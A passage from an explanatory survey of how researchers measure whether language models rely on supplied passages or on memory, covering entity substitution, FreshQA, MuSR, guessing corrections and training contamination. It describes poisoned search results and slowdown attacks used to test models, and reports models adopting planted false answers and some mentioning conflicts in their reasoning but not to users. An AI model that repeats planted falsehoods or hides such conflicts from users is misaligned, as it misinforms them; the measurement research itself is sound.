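| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |

After standard distillation, the student had become less responsive to the paper's content. An ordinary benchmark would miss this because it would report only the first row, where standard distillation looks like an improvement. Rewording the evidence without changing its meaning barely affected accuracy, so general sensitivity to edits does not explain the result.

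Memory probably explains much of it. Before distillation, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when given no document, and divided the questions into quarters by the strength of that preference. Distillation raised the share of original answers the student kept from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest.

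The third row, which the paper calls evidence bypass, avoids one weakness of the memorisation ratio because it keeps answers that are neither original nor substitute in the denominator. In the worked example above, bypass would be 20% for the first model and 2% for the second. The second model scores well even though it could hardly answer anything, so researchers also need the accuracy on altered documents. One variant of the training reduced bypass from 35.8% to 27.2% while accuracy on the altered papers slipped from 39.2% to 38.5%, because the student had stopped giving many of the old answers without learning to give the new ones.

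Xu and colleagues also prove that one document per question is not enough. If each question comes with only one document, a lookup table from questions to answers could match every reply of a model that reads the documents and answers correctly, without using the documents at all. With two documents that support different answers, the table has to give the same reply for both, so it can be right at most half the time. Their proof concerns training data, but the argument applies equally to a test set such as SQuAD, however large.

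### Whether a model should follow a false passage

All these measures depend on which answer counts as correct, and researchers disagree about that. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to answer "Taiwan", arguing that users expect answers to agree with the retrieved text and that a model that relies on memorized answers cannot adjust when facts change. For example, a company that gives a model this month's price list wants answers based on that list.

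The case against following the altered passage is that it is false, and a model that repeats it misinforms the user. In studies of malicious passages, the attacker wants the model to follow the text. Longpre and colleagues accepted part of this argument. When they swapped in answers of the wrong type, they wrote that a model might have good reason not to rely on the text, and that keeping the original answer could offer some protection against misinformation. Xu and colleagues also warn against treating a model's tendency to follow altered documents as a general test of trustworthiness.

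Recent models mostly follow the text unless told otherwise. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence, so it often had no correct answer to abandon. But in a variant that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it still adopted the false one on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the result.

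How often models followed the false sentence depended heavily on their instructions. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 100 of the questions, telling them either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five followed the false sentence in nearly every case. Under the second, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. A study that reports how often a model follows false text, but not what the model was instructed to do, omits what may be the largest influence on the result.

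Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, argue that a model should tell the user when its own knowledge conflicts with a document, whichever answer it gives. They tested five recent models on questions that all five could answer reliably without help, then added a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the contradiction. In most failures, the model adopted the document's answer and gave no sign of a problem. Google's Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

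This third position seems the most sensible for a deployed system, because the user can then check which source is out of date. It is less useful for measuring an attack, because researchers still need to know which source determined the answer.

### What a rejected passage can show

A more basic objection to entity substitution is that it puts the model in an unusual situation. Someone who knows the history and reads that America declared war on Taiwan in 1917 would suspect a mistake. If a model answers "Germany", it may have ignored the passage or sensibly rejected it. Both cases count as reliance on memory in the memorisation ratio.

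Jeripity Venkata argues that the models of 2021 resisted contradictions that recent ones accept because swapping a name leaves surrounding details that still fit the original answer. This is plausible, but *Three Regimes* did not compare swapped passages with fluent ones on the same questions. The change of models is at least as good an explanation, since T5 had trained on many of the test questions. *Task Matters* also found no consistent effect of plausibility. Under the passage-only instruction, making the contradiction implausible reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 29 points but raised Mistral-7B's by 10.

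Models probably detect the conflict in at least some of the cases where they reject the passage. Luo and colleagues found that every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when its explanation mentioned the conflict. These explanations can therefore help distinguish rejecting the passage from overlooking the conflict, although a model may detect the conflict without mentioning it.

The main reply to the objection is that there are few other ways to test a model on facts it already knows. Deleting the passage shows whether the model can answer without it, but not whether the model used the passage when it had it. Invented facts that contradict nothing avoid the oddity of contradicting a known fact, but they can't show what a model does when it already has an answer. Conflicts also arise in ordinary use. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) tests both constructed contradictions and ones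 that models meet during multi-step searches. For some of the constructed ones, it adds a control with the same question and the same number of passages but no conflict, which helps separate the effect of the contradiction from that of the extra text.

The objection also applies only to the reply "Germany", which is ambiguous, since "Taiwan" shows that the model read the passage and used it. To test a filter or an attack, a researcher could fix the instruction, select known questions on which the model follows the swapped passage, and count how many of those answers stay the same when the filter or attack is applied. The model's memory of the original answers could not hide the damage, because every selected answer came from the passage. With recent models and an instruction to use only the document, the selection would discard few questions. An attack that merely made the model suspicious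 would also cause it to answer "Germany", so a fall in the count would show that the passage had lost its influence but not why.

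## FreshQA and the attempt to stay ahead of training data, 2023 onwards

Researchers can ask about facts that changed after a model's training ended, instead of altering a passage. A model that finished training in 2021 cannot have memorised who won a prize in 2023, so it has to find the name in a search result. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA in *FreshLLMs* to test whether models give correct and current answers. It has 600 questions, and its maintainers revise the reference answers as the world changes. Researchers who study attacks later adopted the questions.

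### Four kinds of question

AI researchers and paid freelancers wrote questions that a person might type into a search engine. Vu and colleagues grouped the questions by how often their answers change, and put questions that assume something untrue in a separate group.

| Type | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh corgi |
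| Slow-changing (over several years) | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
| Fast-changing (within about a year) | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? | *Babylon* |
| False premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He was not allowed to play |

The test set has 500 questions, 125 of each type, and the other 100 are for development. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. A question can move between types. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become fast-changing if he remarried.

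The researchers judged every reply themselves under two standards. Relaxed requires a correct main answer but allows small errors elsewhere, while Strict requires every claim to be correct and current. One model replied that the United Nations had 193 members as of September 2021, when the model's training data ended. This passes Relaxed but fails Strict, because it leaves open whether the number has changed. Under both standards, a reply to a false-premise question has to point out the mistake, so "zero" is marked wrong when the question is how many times Jeremy Corbyn has served as British prime minister. Two judges agreed on 99% of a sample of 100 answers under Relaxed and 96% under Strict.

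Estimates of stored knowledge depend heavily on the grading standard. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 35.2% on slow-changing questions under Relaxed but 4.0% under Strict. The gap arose largely because it kept mentioning its training date. Using the Strict score as closed-book accuracy would therefore greatly underestimate k, the share of questions the model already knows. The 2023 figures below are Relaxed scores.

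### The results of April 2023

Vu and colleagues ran every system on the same day, 26 April 2023, because some of the systems could change over time. Their search method, FreshPrompt, sends the question to Google, arranges the results with the newest last, and puts them in the context after five worked examples.

| Relaxed accuracy (%) | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing | False premise | All |
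|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no search | 61.1 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 84.9 | 70.4 | 51.2 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4, no search | 69.0 | 35.2 | 14.4 | 66.9 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 95.2 | 79.2 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| Google's top answer, no model | 77.8 | 56.0 | 42.4 | 12.9 | 47.4 |

FreshPrompt, which adds search results and worked examples to the prompt, raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 points on fast-changing questions, 44 on slow-changing ones, 26 on never-changing ones and 8 on those with false premises. If a filtering defence deleted every search result and GPT-4 answered from memory, accuracy would fall by about 47 points on fast-changing questions but only about 8 on false-premise ones, even though the filter did equal damage to the context. These losses are approximate, since the worked examples, a few of which showed how to handle a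 false premise, may account for some of the gain.

The date of an answer affected accuracy even more than how often the answer changed. Among questions with valid premises, GPT-4 correctly answered from memory 80.9% of those about knowledge from before 2022 and 14.9% of those about later knowledge.

### How much recent models know without search

The maintainers were still updating FreshQA in 2026. On the FreshLLMs project page, they promise a new version weekly or on request. A copy of the page held by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists dated versions up to May 2025, with a few gaps. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a version dated 21 April 2026 in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*.

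Yang and colleagues tested fourteen models without search on 418 of the questions, excluding yes-or-no questions and those with false premises. Scores averaged 54.7%, ranging from 37.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, to 69.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. On a subset of 90 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 39.6% on questions with valid premises. The judging and the exact questions differ, but the newer models answered from memory and were graded against reference answers that the maintainers had kept up to date.

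Even the fast-changing questions now give limited protection. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, selected 49 fast-changing, multi-step questions from FreshQA. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, answered 34 correctly without search and 42 with OpenAI's own search tool. With three other search tools it answered between 31 and 33, no better than without search. When it was not set to reason at length, its score without search fell to 22, so k can depend on the reasoning setting as well as on the model.

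The dates largely explain the high score. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. Of the 49 questions, 33 asked for the answer as of 2025 and the other 16 for an earlier year, so many of the answers could have been in the training data. GPT-5.4 did much worse on *SealQA* (2025), a harder set that Vu helped to write, answering 29.7% of its 64 fast-changing questions from memory. A third of those questions concern 2026, but their writers also revised them until leading models failed, so the low score is not due to recency alone.

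### Why recency protects only some of the questions

Updating FreshQA's reference answers doesn't keep its never-changing questions ahead of training data. For example, thousands of newspaper articles had mentioned the Queen's corgis before FreshQA was written, and the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web probably includes some of them.

A model can also reject a false premise without search when the underlying facts are old. For example, one that knows the list of British prime ministers can reject the question about Corbyn. Going by the published percentages, GPT-4 without search rejected 78 of the 93 false premises about matters before 2022, but only 5 of the 31 about later ones. It could not have learned from training that Djokovic missed a tournament in January 2022. Search pages also seem to help less with false-premise questions because few pages are written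 to deny something that never happened, which may be why Google's top answer scored only 12.9% on them.

Knowing the facts isn't always enough to reject a false premise. When Vu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check the premise first, its score with search rose from 41.1% to 63.7% on false-premise questions but fell from 68.9% to 33.5% on valid ones. On *SealQA*, GPT-4o-mini without search got none of the false-premise questions right. So a failure on such a question may be due to how readily the model challenges the user, and a success is weak evidence that it read the page.

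A newer model may be able to answer slow-changing and fast-changing questions from its training data. If an actor's latest film came out in March, a model whose data ends in January needs a web page to name it, but one whose data ends in June may not. Revising the reference answer helps only if the answer has changed again since the newer model's data ended. A model can also be right by accident when an old answer returns. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner in April 2023, so a model trained in 2021 could name it correctly from out-of-date knowledge.

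A model's stated training cutoff is also not a reliable guide to what it knows. Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT, with a stated cutoff of September 2021, could describe Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### What the question types predict about false search results

FreshQA's labels still help predict how often a model repeats false text. Yang and colleagues let models search the web, rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, and counted how often that answer appeared in the final reply. They then repeated the count using only questions a model had answered correctly without search in at least two of three attempts.

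| False answer adopted, fourteen models pooled (%) | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 59.7 | 66.1 | 76.6 |
| Questions the model had answered correctly without search | 53.9 | 53.6 | 56.1 |

Across all questions, fast-changing ones look 17 points more vulnerable than never-changing ones, but the difference is about 2 points among questions the models could already answer. This suggests that the labels matter mainly because models know fewer of the fast-changing answers. But the pattern does not hold for every model. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the false answer on 17.4% of the never-changing questions it knew and 34.4% of the fast-changing ones.

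The figures also show that models only partly resist being misled about well-known facts. All fourteen models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

The 76.6% may overstate the effect of the false pages, because some of the planted answers were earlier correct answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. A model with outdated knowledge might have given the same name without any attack, and that answer would still count as a success for the false page. The second row of the table largely avoids this problem because it includes only questions for which the model had already shown that it knew the current answer.

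### Stable answers or dependence on the page

Ideally, an attack study would use questions that a model cannot answer without the page and that other researchers can test again later. Fast-changing questions best meet the first requirement, but they are the hardest to retest because the answers and web pages change, and a search engine may return different results the following week.

An expired reference answer can even reverse a result. Suppose a researcher in 2026 tests a model trained in early 2023, still using *Babylon* as the reference for Brad Pitt's latest film. The model will be marked wrong if it reads a current page and names a later film. If a filter deletes that page, the model will answer *Babylon* from memory and be marked right, so the filter will appear to improve accuracy. Expired answers are common enough to matter. Hu and colleagues reviewed the failures of two leading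 systems and found that 76% of the errors in the reference data arose because the answer had changed. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found outdated answers in a considerable share of the questions in five popular benchmarks that nobody updates.

Researchers can restore some reproducibility by saving the data a test uses. Yang and colleagues fixed the reference answers as of 21 April 2026, gave the model that date and excluded later search results. They also reused stored results when a model repeated a search. Anyone who has the saved pages can repeat the test on the same model. But a model trained in 2027 will probably have seen many of the answers, so its result on those pages will not be comparable. This problem is smaller for open models, whose files researchers can keep indefinitely, than for commercial models, which providers change or withdraw.

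The other solution is to choose questions whose answers rarely change, as Kumar and colleagues did for their slowdown attack. The reference answers then stay correct, and different laboratories can compare results. But these answers have had years to spread across the web and into training data. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 69% of never-changing questions from memory, compared with 14% of fast-changing ones. Choosing stable questions therefore raises k, which reduces the measured damage from an attack or a filter.

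A workable compromise is to choose questions whose answers changed after the model's training ended, save the pages that contain the new answers, and ask the model each question once without its page. The last step checks whether the model already knows the answer, which is necessary because training dates are unreliable and answers sometimes change back to earlier ones. Vu and colleagues' question writers recorded the year each answer last changed, which makes the selection easier. The resulting set would be small and suit only models whose training ended at about the same time.

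### The first human on Mars

Kumar and colleagues paired one of their FreshQA questions, "What year did the first human land on Mars?", with a Wikipedia article about sending people to Mars. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, answered that no human had landed there yet.

That answer is correct, and a model can give it without reading any page. No one had landed on Mars at any time covered by its training data, and a landing would have been among the most widely reported events in history. The model would most likely give the same answer whether its context held the full article, the article with a slowdown attack in it, an irrelevant sentence left by a filter, or nothing, so accuracy would be 100% in all four cases. In one version of the attack, o1's reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624, and it still replied that nobody had landed. The increase in tokens is real, but the correct answer doesn't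 show whether the model could still use the article.

Entity substitution does not help here because the article contains no year of landing to replace. A researcher would have to invent a landing and write it into the article, which would test whether the model accepts an extraordinary claim.

FreshQA's marking rules may even favour memory on this question, because they require a definite statement that the premise is wrong. If a filter removed the useful text and the model had been told to use only the page, a careful model would reply that the page does not mention a landing. That reply would probably be marked wrong, while one that ignored the instruction and drew on memory would be marked right.

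If someone lands on Mars, the question will have a real answer that existing models can learn only from a page. It will be a good test of reading for a few months, until companies train new models on the news.

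## MuSR and stories whose answers are not published facts, 2023 onwards

A test can also ask about events invented for the test. If a murder story has a made-up victim and two made-up suspects, no newspaper or encyclopedia names the murderer, and a model with newer training data has no advantage unless that data includes the story. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *MuSR*, a test of this kind with 756 questions about stories written by GPT-4, to measure reasoning. Researchers who study slowdown attacks later adopted the questions.

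MuSR stands for multistep soft reasoning. Soft reasoning is inference that needs unstated common sense as well as the facts in the text. For example, a reader who learns that a barista was busy with a customer's latte art can infer that the barista didn't see the manager take something out of the fridge. A typical MuSR answer depends on ten or eleven reasoning steps.

Using fiction doesn't stop a model from recalling the answer, because the culprit in a famous detective novel is a published fact. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes WHODUNIT, a test based on stories by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. GPT-4o named the right culprit in 84% of them, and changing the characters' names reduced this by only 1 to 3%. The model may have worked out the culprits from the plots or recognised the stories despite the new names. DetectBench, another detective test, took its puzzles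 from a website that models may have trained on.

### How the answer comes before the story

In MuSR, software fixes the answer before GPT-4 writes any of the story. It starts with a set of core facts, F, and a program, Φ, that works out the answer a to a question q from those facts:

Φ(F, q) = a.

In a murder mystery, F lists the facts about each suspect, and Φ selects the suspect who has means, motive and opportunity, so the answer can be determined without reading the finished story.

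GPT-4 then expands each core fact into a reasoning tree. For example, if the core fact is that a suspect had an opportunity, GPT-4 writes three statements that together imply this. Two are scenario facts, which appear in the story, and the third is a common-sense fact that most people would accept. GPT-4 can split a scenario fact again in the same way, but Sprague and colleagues found that trees one or two levels deep gave the best stories. GPT-4 often failed to write facts with enough content to split further.

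Checks called validators reject statements that would give the answer away. Most just look for forbidden words. One keeps the word "motive" out of the lower levels of a murder mystery's trees, so the reader has to infer the motive. If GPT-4 cannot produce an acceptable set of statements in three attempts, the software leaves that fact as it is.

Finally, GPT-4 turns the scenario facts into a story, without the common-sense facts. GPT-4 tended to drop facts when it wrote the whole story at once, so the researchers had it write a separate chapter for each suspect and then joined the chapters. In a trial on 25 murder mysteries, this raised the average length from 428 to 924 words and the share of scenario facts conveyed from 67% to 93%. Adding the validators raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 60% to 84%. Sprague and colleagues read the 60% as a sign that the stories were inconsistent, although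 25 stories give only a rough estimate.

### A miniature murder mystery

This invented example follows the same steps. Hale, who owns a plant nursery, is killed with a fencing sword in his greenhouse. The software creates two suspects, Nora and Theo, and randomly chooses Nora as the murderer. It gives her all three incriminating facts. Theo gets two of the three, also chosen at random, and a suspicious fact unrelated to the murder.

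| Core fact in F | Scenario facts, included in the story | Common sense, left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Nora has a means | The weapon was a fencing sword. Nora fences every week. | People who fence can get hold of a sword. |
| Nora has a motive | Nora ran the nursery unpaid because Hale had promised it to her. On Monday he gave it to a cousin. | A broken promise of this size can make someone want revenge. |
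| Nora has an opportunity | Hale died in the greenhouse just after seven. Nora waters the seedlings there at seven every evening. | People are usually where their routine takes them. |
| Theo has a means | The weapon was a fencing sword. Theo repairs swords for the fencing club. | People who repair swords have swords to hand. |
| Theo has a motive | Theo owed Hale a large sum. Hale had threatened to sue. | Some people would kill to escape a debt. |
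| Theo is suspicious | Theo burned some papers. He did it the morning after the murder. | People sometimes burn papers to hide something. |

A very short story made from the middle column might read as follows.

> The detective found Nora packing her mask for her weekly fencing class. She had run Hale's nursery for ten years without pay, because he had promised it to her, and on Monday he had given it to a cousin. Every evening at seven she watered the seedlings in the greenhouse. Hale had died there just after seven, with a fencing sword beside him. Theo, who repaired swords for the fencing club, owed Hale a large sum, and Hale had threatened to sue. The morning after the murder, a neighbour saw Theo burning papers.

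A reader can infer that both suspects could have got a sword and had a reason to kill Hale. Only Nora has a connection to the greenhouse at the right time, so the answer is Nora. The burned papers make Theo look suspicious, but Φ does not depend on them.

MuSR's own stories are longer and less tidy. In one, someone kills a young man called Mack with nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. Mackenzie was there, had bought nunchaku a week earlier and had lost the team captaincy to Mack. Mack used to ridicule Ana's religion, and she had left for the site in the same car as him. She keeps nervously cleaning the car while the detective questions her. Nothing connects her with the weapon, so the evidence points to Mackenzie.

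### Where someone would look, and who should do what

MuSR has 250 murder mysteries, 256 object-placement questions and 250 team-allocation questions. In the object-placement stories, people move items, and the task is to say where one of them would look for an item. The correct answer is the last place that person saw the item moved to, or its original place if they never saw it move. The set of facts behind each story, F, lists the moves and who saw each one. Everyone except the mover has a one-in-three chance of seeing a move. The reasoning trees add reasons why someone did or didn't see it, such as a barista being busy with latte art.

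*ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) retells a MuSR story in which Emily sees some spare paints on a mixing table. David later moves them to a supply rack while her back is turned. When asked where Emily would look for the paints, a model should answer the table. A model that searches the story for their final location will wrongly answer the rack.

In team allocation, the reader assigns three people to two tasks, so two of them must share one. F gives each person a skill score of 0, 1 or 2 for each task, and each pair a teamwork score. Φ adds up the scores for every possible assignment and picks the highest. Suppose Ida scores 2 for cooking, Jon and Kay each score 1 for serving, and Jon and Kay have a teamwork score of 2. Putting Ida in the kitchen and the others in the dining room scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. The story replaces these numbers with anecdotes about past jobs and old quarrels. Readers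 may judge an anecdote slightly differently, so the software requires the best assignment to score at least 2 points more than any other.

### Common sense without the answer

Knowledge of real people and events cannot help a model choose between Nora and Theo, because the software chose between them at random. Unless the model saw the story in training, k, the share of questions whose answers it already knows, is zero. A MuSR question requires the page and has an answer that will not go out of date, whereas researchers using FreshQA have to choose between questions that require the page and questions with stable answers.

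Stored knowledge still affects results on MuSR. The average murder mystery or team-allocation question relies on nine common-sense facts that the story leaves out, and the average object-placement question relies on six. The model has to supply these facts from its training. It therefore needs both the story and stored knowledge to answer a MuSR question, whereas it can name the capital of Australia from stored knowledge alone.

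A wrong answer after an attack could therefore mean that the model lost track of the facts in the story or that it drew a poor inference from them. A researcher could separate the two by also asking about something the story states outright, such as when Nora waters the seedlings. If the model answers that correctly but still accuses Theo, the attack has probably disturbed its reasoning rather than its reading.

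### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Sprague and colleagues tested people on 34 murder mysteries, 34 team allocations and 40 object placements, with three people answering each question. Four of the seven participants had co-written the paper, and the other three were students who did not know the dataset. Their average accuracy was 92.1% on the murders, 95.1% on the teams and 90.0% on the objects. The table gives their majority-vote scores, which were higher. The GPT-4 rows are from Sprague and colleagues. Wang and Zang tested the other two models on 608 of the questions, giving each model four solved examples and letting it reason before answering.

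| Accuracy (%) | Murder mysteries | Object placements | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4, question only | 64.8 | 43.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4, method explained | 80.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4, method and one solved example | 86.0 | 72.3 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model (2026) | 67.5 | 53.7 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (2026) | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
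| People, majority vote | 94.1 | 95.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 did much better when the prompt explained how to solve the puzzle, for example that the murderer must have a means, a motive and an opportunity. Telling it to think step by step without this explanation made almost no difference. Many of its mistakes when given only the question may therefore have occurred because the prompt left out the puzzle's rules, rather than because GPT-4 misread the story.

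Three years later, Kimi K3 did much better than GPT-4 on object placements but no better on the other two tasks. Stronger 2026 models may score higher.

The prompt and settings matter so much that scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of reasoning from evidence to explanations, gave every model the same direct instruction. On the murder mysteries, GPT-4o scored 68.0% and the newer GPT-5.4 only 60.8%. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of several copies of the same model. On MuSR, GPT-5 mini scored 29.0% by itself and 64.8% in a team with managers and reviewers.

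Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.3% alone in the same study. Random guessing would have scored at least 24.6% on any of the three tasks, so many of the failures were probably replies in an unusable format rather than wrong choices. An attack could also lower accuracy this way, if a longer or stranger context causes the model to end without naming an option, even if it understood the story. Researchers who use MuSR should therefore count unusable replies separately from wrong answers.

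### Answering with the story withheld

No one appears to have published a test of how well models answer MuSR questions without the story. Results on other reading tests show why one is needed. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the passages from RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams. Models had scored around 90% with the passages and lost an average of 43% of their accuracy without them. They must therefore still have answered about half the questions correctly, while guessing among four options would get a quarter. On QuALITY, which has longer passages, they lost 56% of their accuracy, but the researchers had already removed the questions that models could answer without the text.

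For murder mysteries, a model without the story should score close to 50%, because it sees only two names and the software picked the murderer at random. It can make more informed guesses about object placements. If the options for a carton of milk include a fridge and a bookshelf, for example, the model can use common sense to choose the fridge.

Sprague and colleagues tested two simple rules that can be applied without understanding the story. Choosing the suspect with the longest chapter got 50.0% of the murder mysteries right. Choosing the most frequently mentioned location got 35.9% of the object placements right, compared with 24.6% for random choice. The researchers describe both results as near chance, but an 11-point difference on 256 questions is probably more than luck. A system can therefore gain some marks without working out who saw what, and it might keep those marks under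 an attack that prevents it from doing so.

Wang and Zang ran the closest thing to a withheld-story test. They had Kimi K3 write a reusable program for each task. For a murder mystery, the program prompts a small model, Kev-4B, to judge the strength of each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, then adds up the results. On the murder mysteries, Kev-4B scored 54.0% when it answered directly and 86.7% with the program. The researchers then replaced Kev-4B's judgments with ones it had made about other stories.

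| Accuracy (%) | Judgments from the right story | Judgments from other stories | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 86.7 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Object placements, where every judgment could be replaced | 71.7 | 28.2 | 24.6 |
| Team allocation | 94.7 | 34.7 | 33.3 |

Accuracy fell to roughly chance on all three tasks, so this system's correct answers came from what Kev-4B had found in the right story. The experiment cannot rule out that a language model has memorized MuSR's answers, because the program that makes the final choice stores no information about individual stories.

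To test this directly, a researcher would only need to ask the 756 questions without the stories and instruct the model to guess. On the 250 murder mysteries, a score above about 56% would be unlikely by chance, and would suggest that the model had memorised answers or found a pattern in the names.

### How guessing shrinks the measured damage

A model that cannot recall the answers and loses the story will still guess some of them correctly. If a filter deleted every story and Kimi K3 then chose at random, the scores above imply that its accuracy would fall by 34.5 points on murder mysteries, 58.1 on object placements and 52.7 on team allocation. A study that used only murder mysteries would therefore report the smallest loss, even though the filter deleted every story in all three tasks.

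Researchers can correct for this by assuming that a model either solves a question or guesses at random. The share it solves is then

(accuracy − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate).

Kimi K3's three scores are almost equal, but if it guessed at random whenever it could not solve a question, they imply that it solved 69% of the murder mysteries, 77% of the object placements and 79% of the team allocations. Without the stories, all three percentages would fall to zero. The assumption of random guessing is crude, because a model that has ruled out two of four locations guesses better than chance.

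With two suspects, a model can also reason badly and still be right half the time. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, point out that a correct final answer doesn't show whether a model used the relevant evidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a MuSR mystery in which a model noted that Milton owned nunchaku, the murder weapon, and then wrote that no direct evidence linked him to the weapon. The model chose the wrong suspect. If equally muddled reasoning had led it to the other suspect, its answer would have been marked correct.

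### Wrong and ambiguous answers

Fixing the answer in advance guarantees that F supports it, but the story might not support it. GPT-4 can leave out a fact or add a detail that incriminates the wrong person. If GPT-4 had left out when Nora waters the seedlings, both she and Theo would have had a means and a motive, and readers could not have known which of them did it.

Sprague and colleagues had GPT-4 check 25 stories per task for missing facts. The murder mysteries conveyed 95% of their scenario facts, the object placements 87% and the team allocations 81%. A missing fact doesn't always matter, since other facts may support the same conclusion. People scored high on the tasks, which suggests that most of the stories still lead to the intended answer.

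The human test also seems to be the only published check of MuSR's answers. The majority disagreed with the official answer on 2 of 34 murder mysteries, 2 of 40 object placements and none of the team allocations. In those four cases, either the majority or the official answer could have been wrong. The samples are also small, so 2 disagreements in 34 are compatible with a disagreement rate of about 1% to 20% across all the murder mysteries.

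Murder mysteries are probably the most ambiguous of the three tasks, because the answer depends on whether a detail counts as a motive or is merely suspicious. In one story, somebody poisoned Murray with bleach that both suspects had access to. Murray had leaked the choreography of one suspect, Gloria, to a rival troupe. The other suspect, a coach named Chris, appears in a three-year-old report about a player who accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. Kimi K3 chose Chris, based on speculation that Murray could have used the report to blackmail him.

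The official answer, Gloria, is the better one because the story gives her a reason for revenge and never mentions blackmail. Kimi K3 mistakenly inferred more than the story supports, but MuSR requires readers to infer things the story doesn't state. The line between justified and excessive inference is unclear, and the instructions given to both people and models reflect this. Under them, a reader who thinks both suspects meet all three conditions should choose the one with the better-established case.

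Several very different systems get similar scores on the murder mysteries. GPT-4 with a solved example reached 86.0%, Kimi K3 84.5% and Kev-4B with its program 86.7%. Ambiguity might explain the similarity, since good readers would tend to score no higher than about 90% if about a tenth of the mysteries had a wrong or doubtful answer. But Clef-Flash, a Cloudflare model that scores a list of options instead of writing text, got 93.0%, so the others had not reached a firm limit unless Clef-Flash had seen the questions before.

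Wrong answers in the key also make an attack look less damaging than it is. A perfect reader is marked wrong on every mislabelled mystery. If an attack reduces that reader to guessing, the reader will be marked right on half of them. With 6% of the labels wrong, measured accuracy would fall from 94% to 50%, while true accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

### Whether models have already trained on MuSR

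MuSR's questions have been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a random 1% of the much larger general text, and found neither copies of MuSR questions nor anything similar. This is good evidence that the later-stage data contains no MuSR questions, but weaker evidence about the general text. It provides little evidence about commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

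Clef-Flash's results are a reason for caution. It scored 98.5% on team allocation and 93.0% on murder mysteries, well above Kimi K3 on both. Yet on a test of predicting how characters in much simpler stories would act, it scored 72% while Kimi K3 scored 100%. Training on MuSR or similar puzzles would produce this pattern, but so might a model design that happens to suit the two tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect of such training. They split 250 MuSR questions in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. In another version, they trained it on new stories generated to share the logical structure of the originals.

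| Olmo 3 accuracy (%) | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66.0 |
| After training on the original questions | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| After training on regenerated stories | 85.8 | 86.2 |

The model improved as much on questions it had not seen as on those it had. If it had memorised who committed each murder, it should have done better on the questions it had seen. It seems to have learned how to solve MuSR puzzles in general, perhaps including patterns in how GPT-4 writes about guilty and innocent characters. It did not improve on True Detective, a set of mysteries written by people, but that comparison is weak because its score there was close to chance before and after.

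A smaller amount of exposure also raised scores. The researchers mixed four variants of each question from one half into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the variants. A real training set would probably contain much less material resembling MuSR. The researchers took the rate of four per 10,000 from programming exercises, which are far more common online than murder puzzles, and they included variants of 125 questions at once, which made up 5% of the training data.

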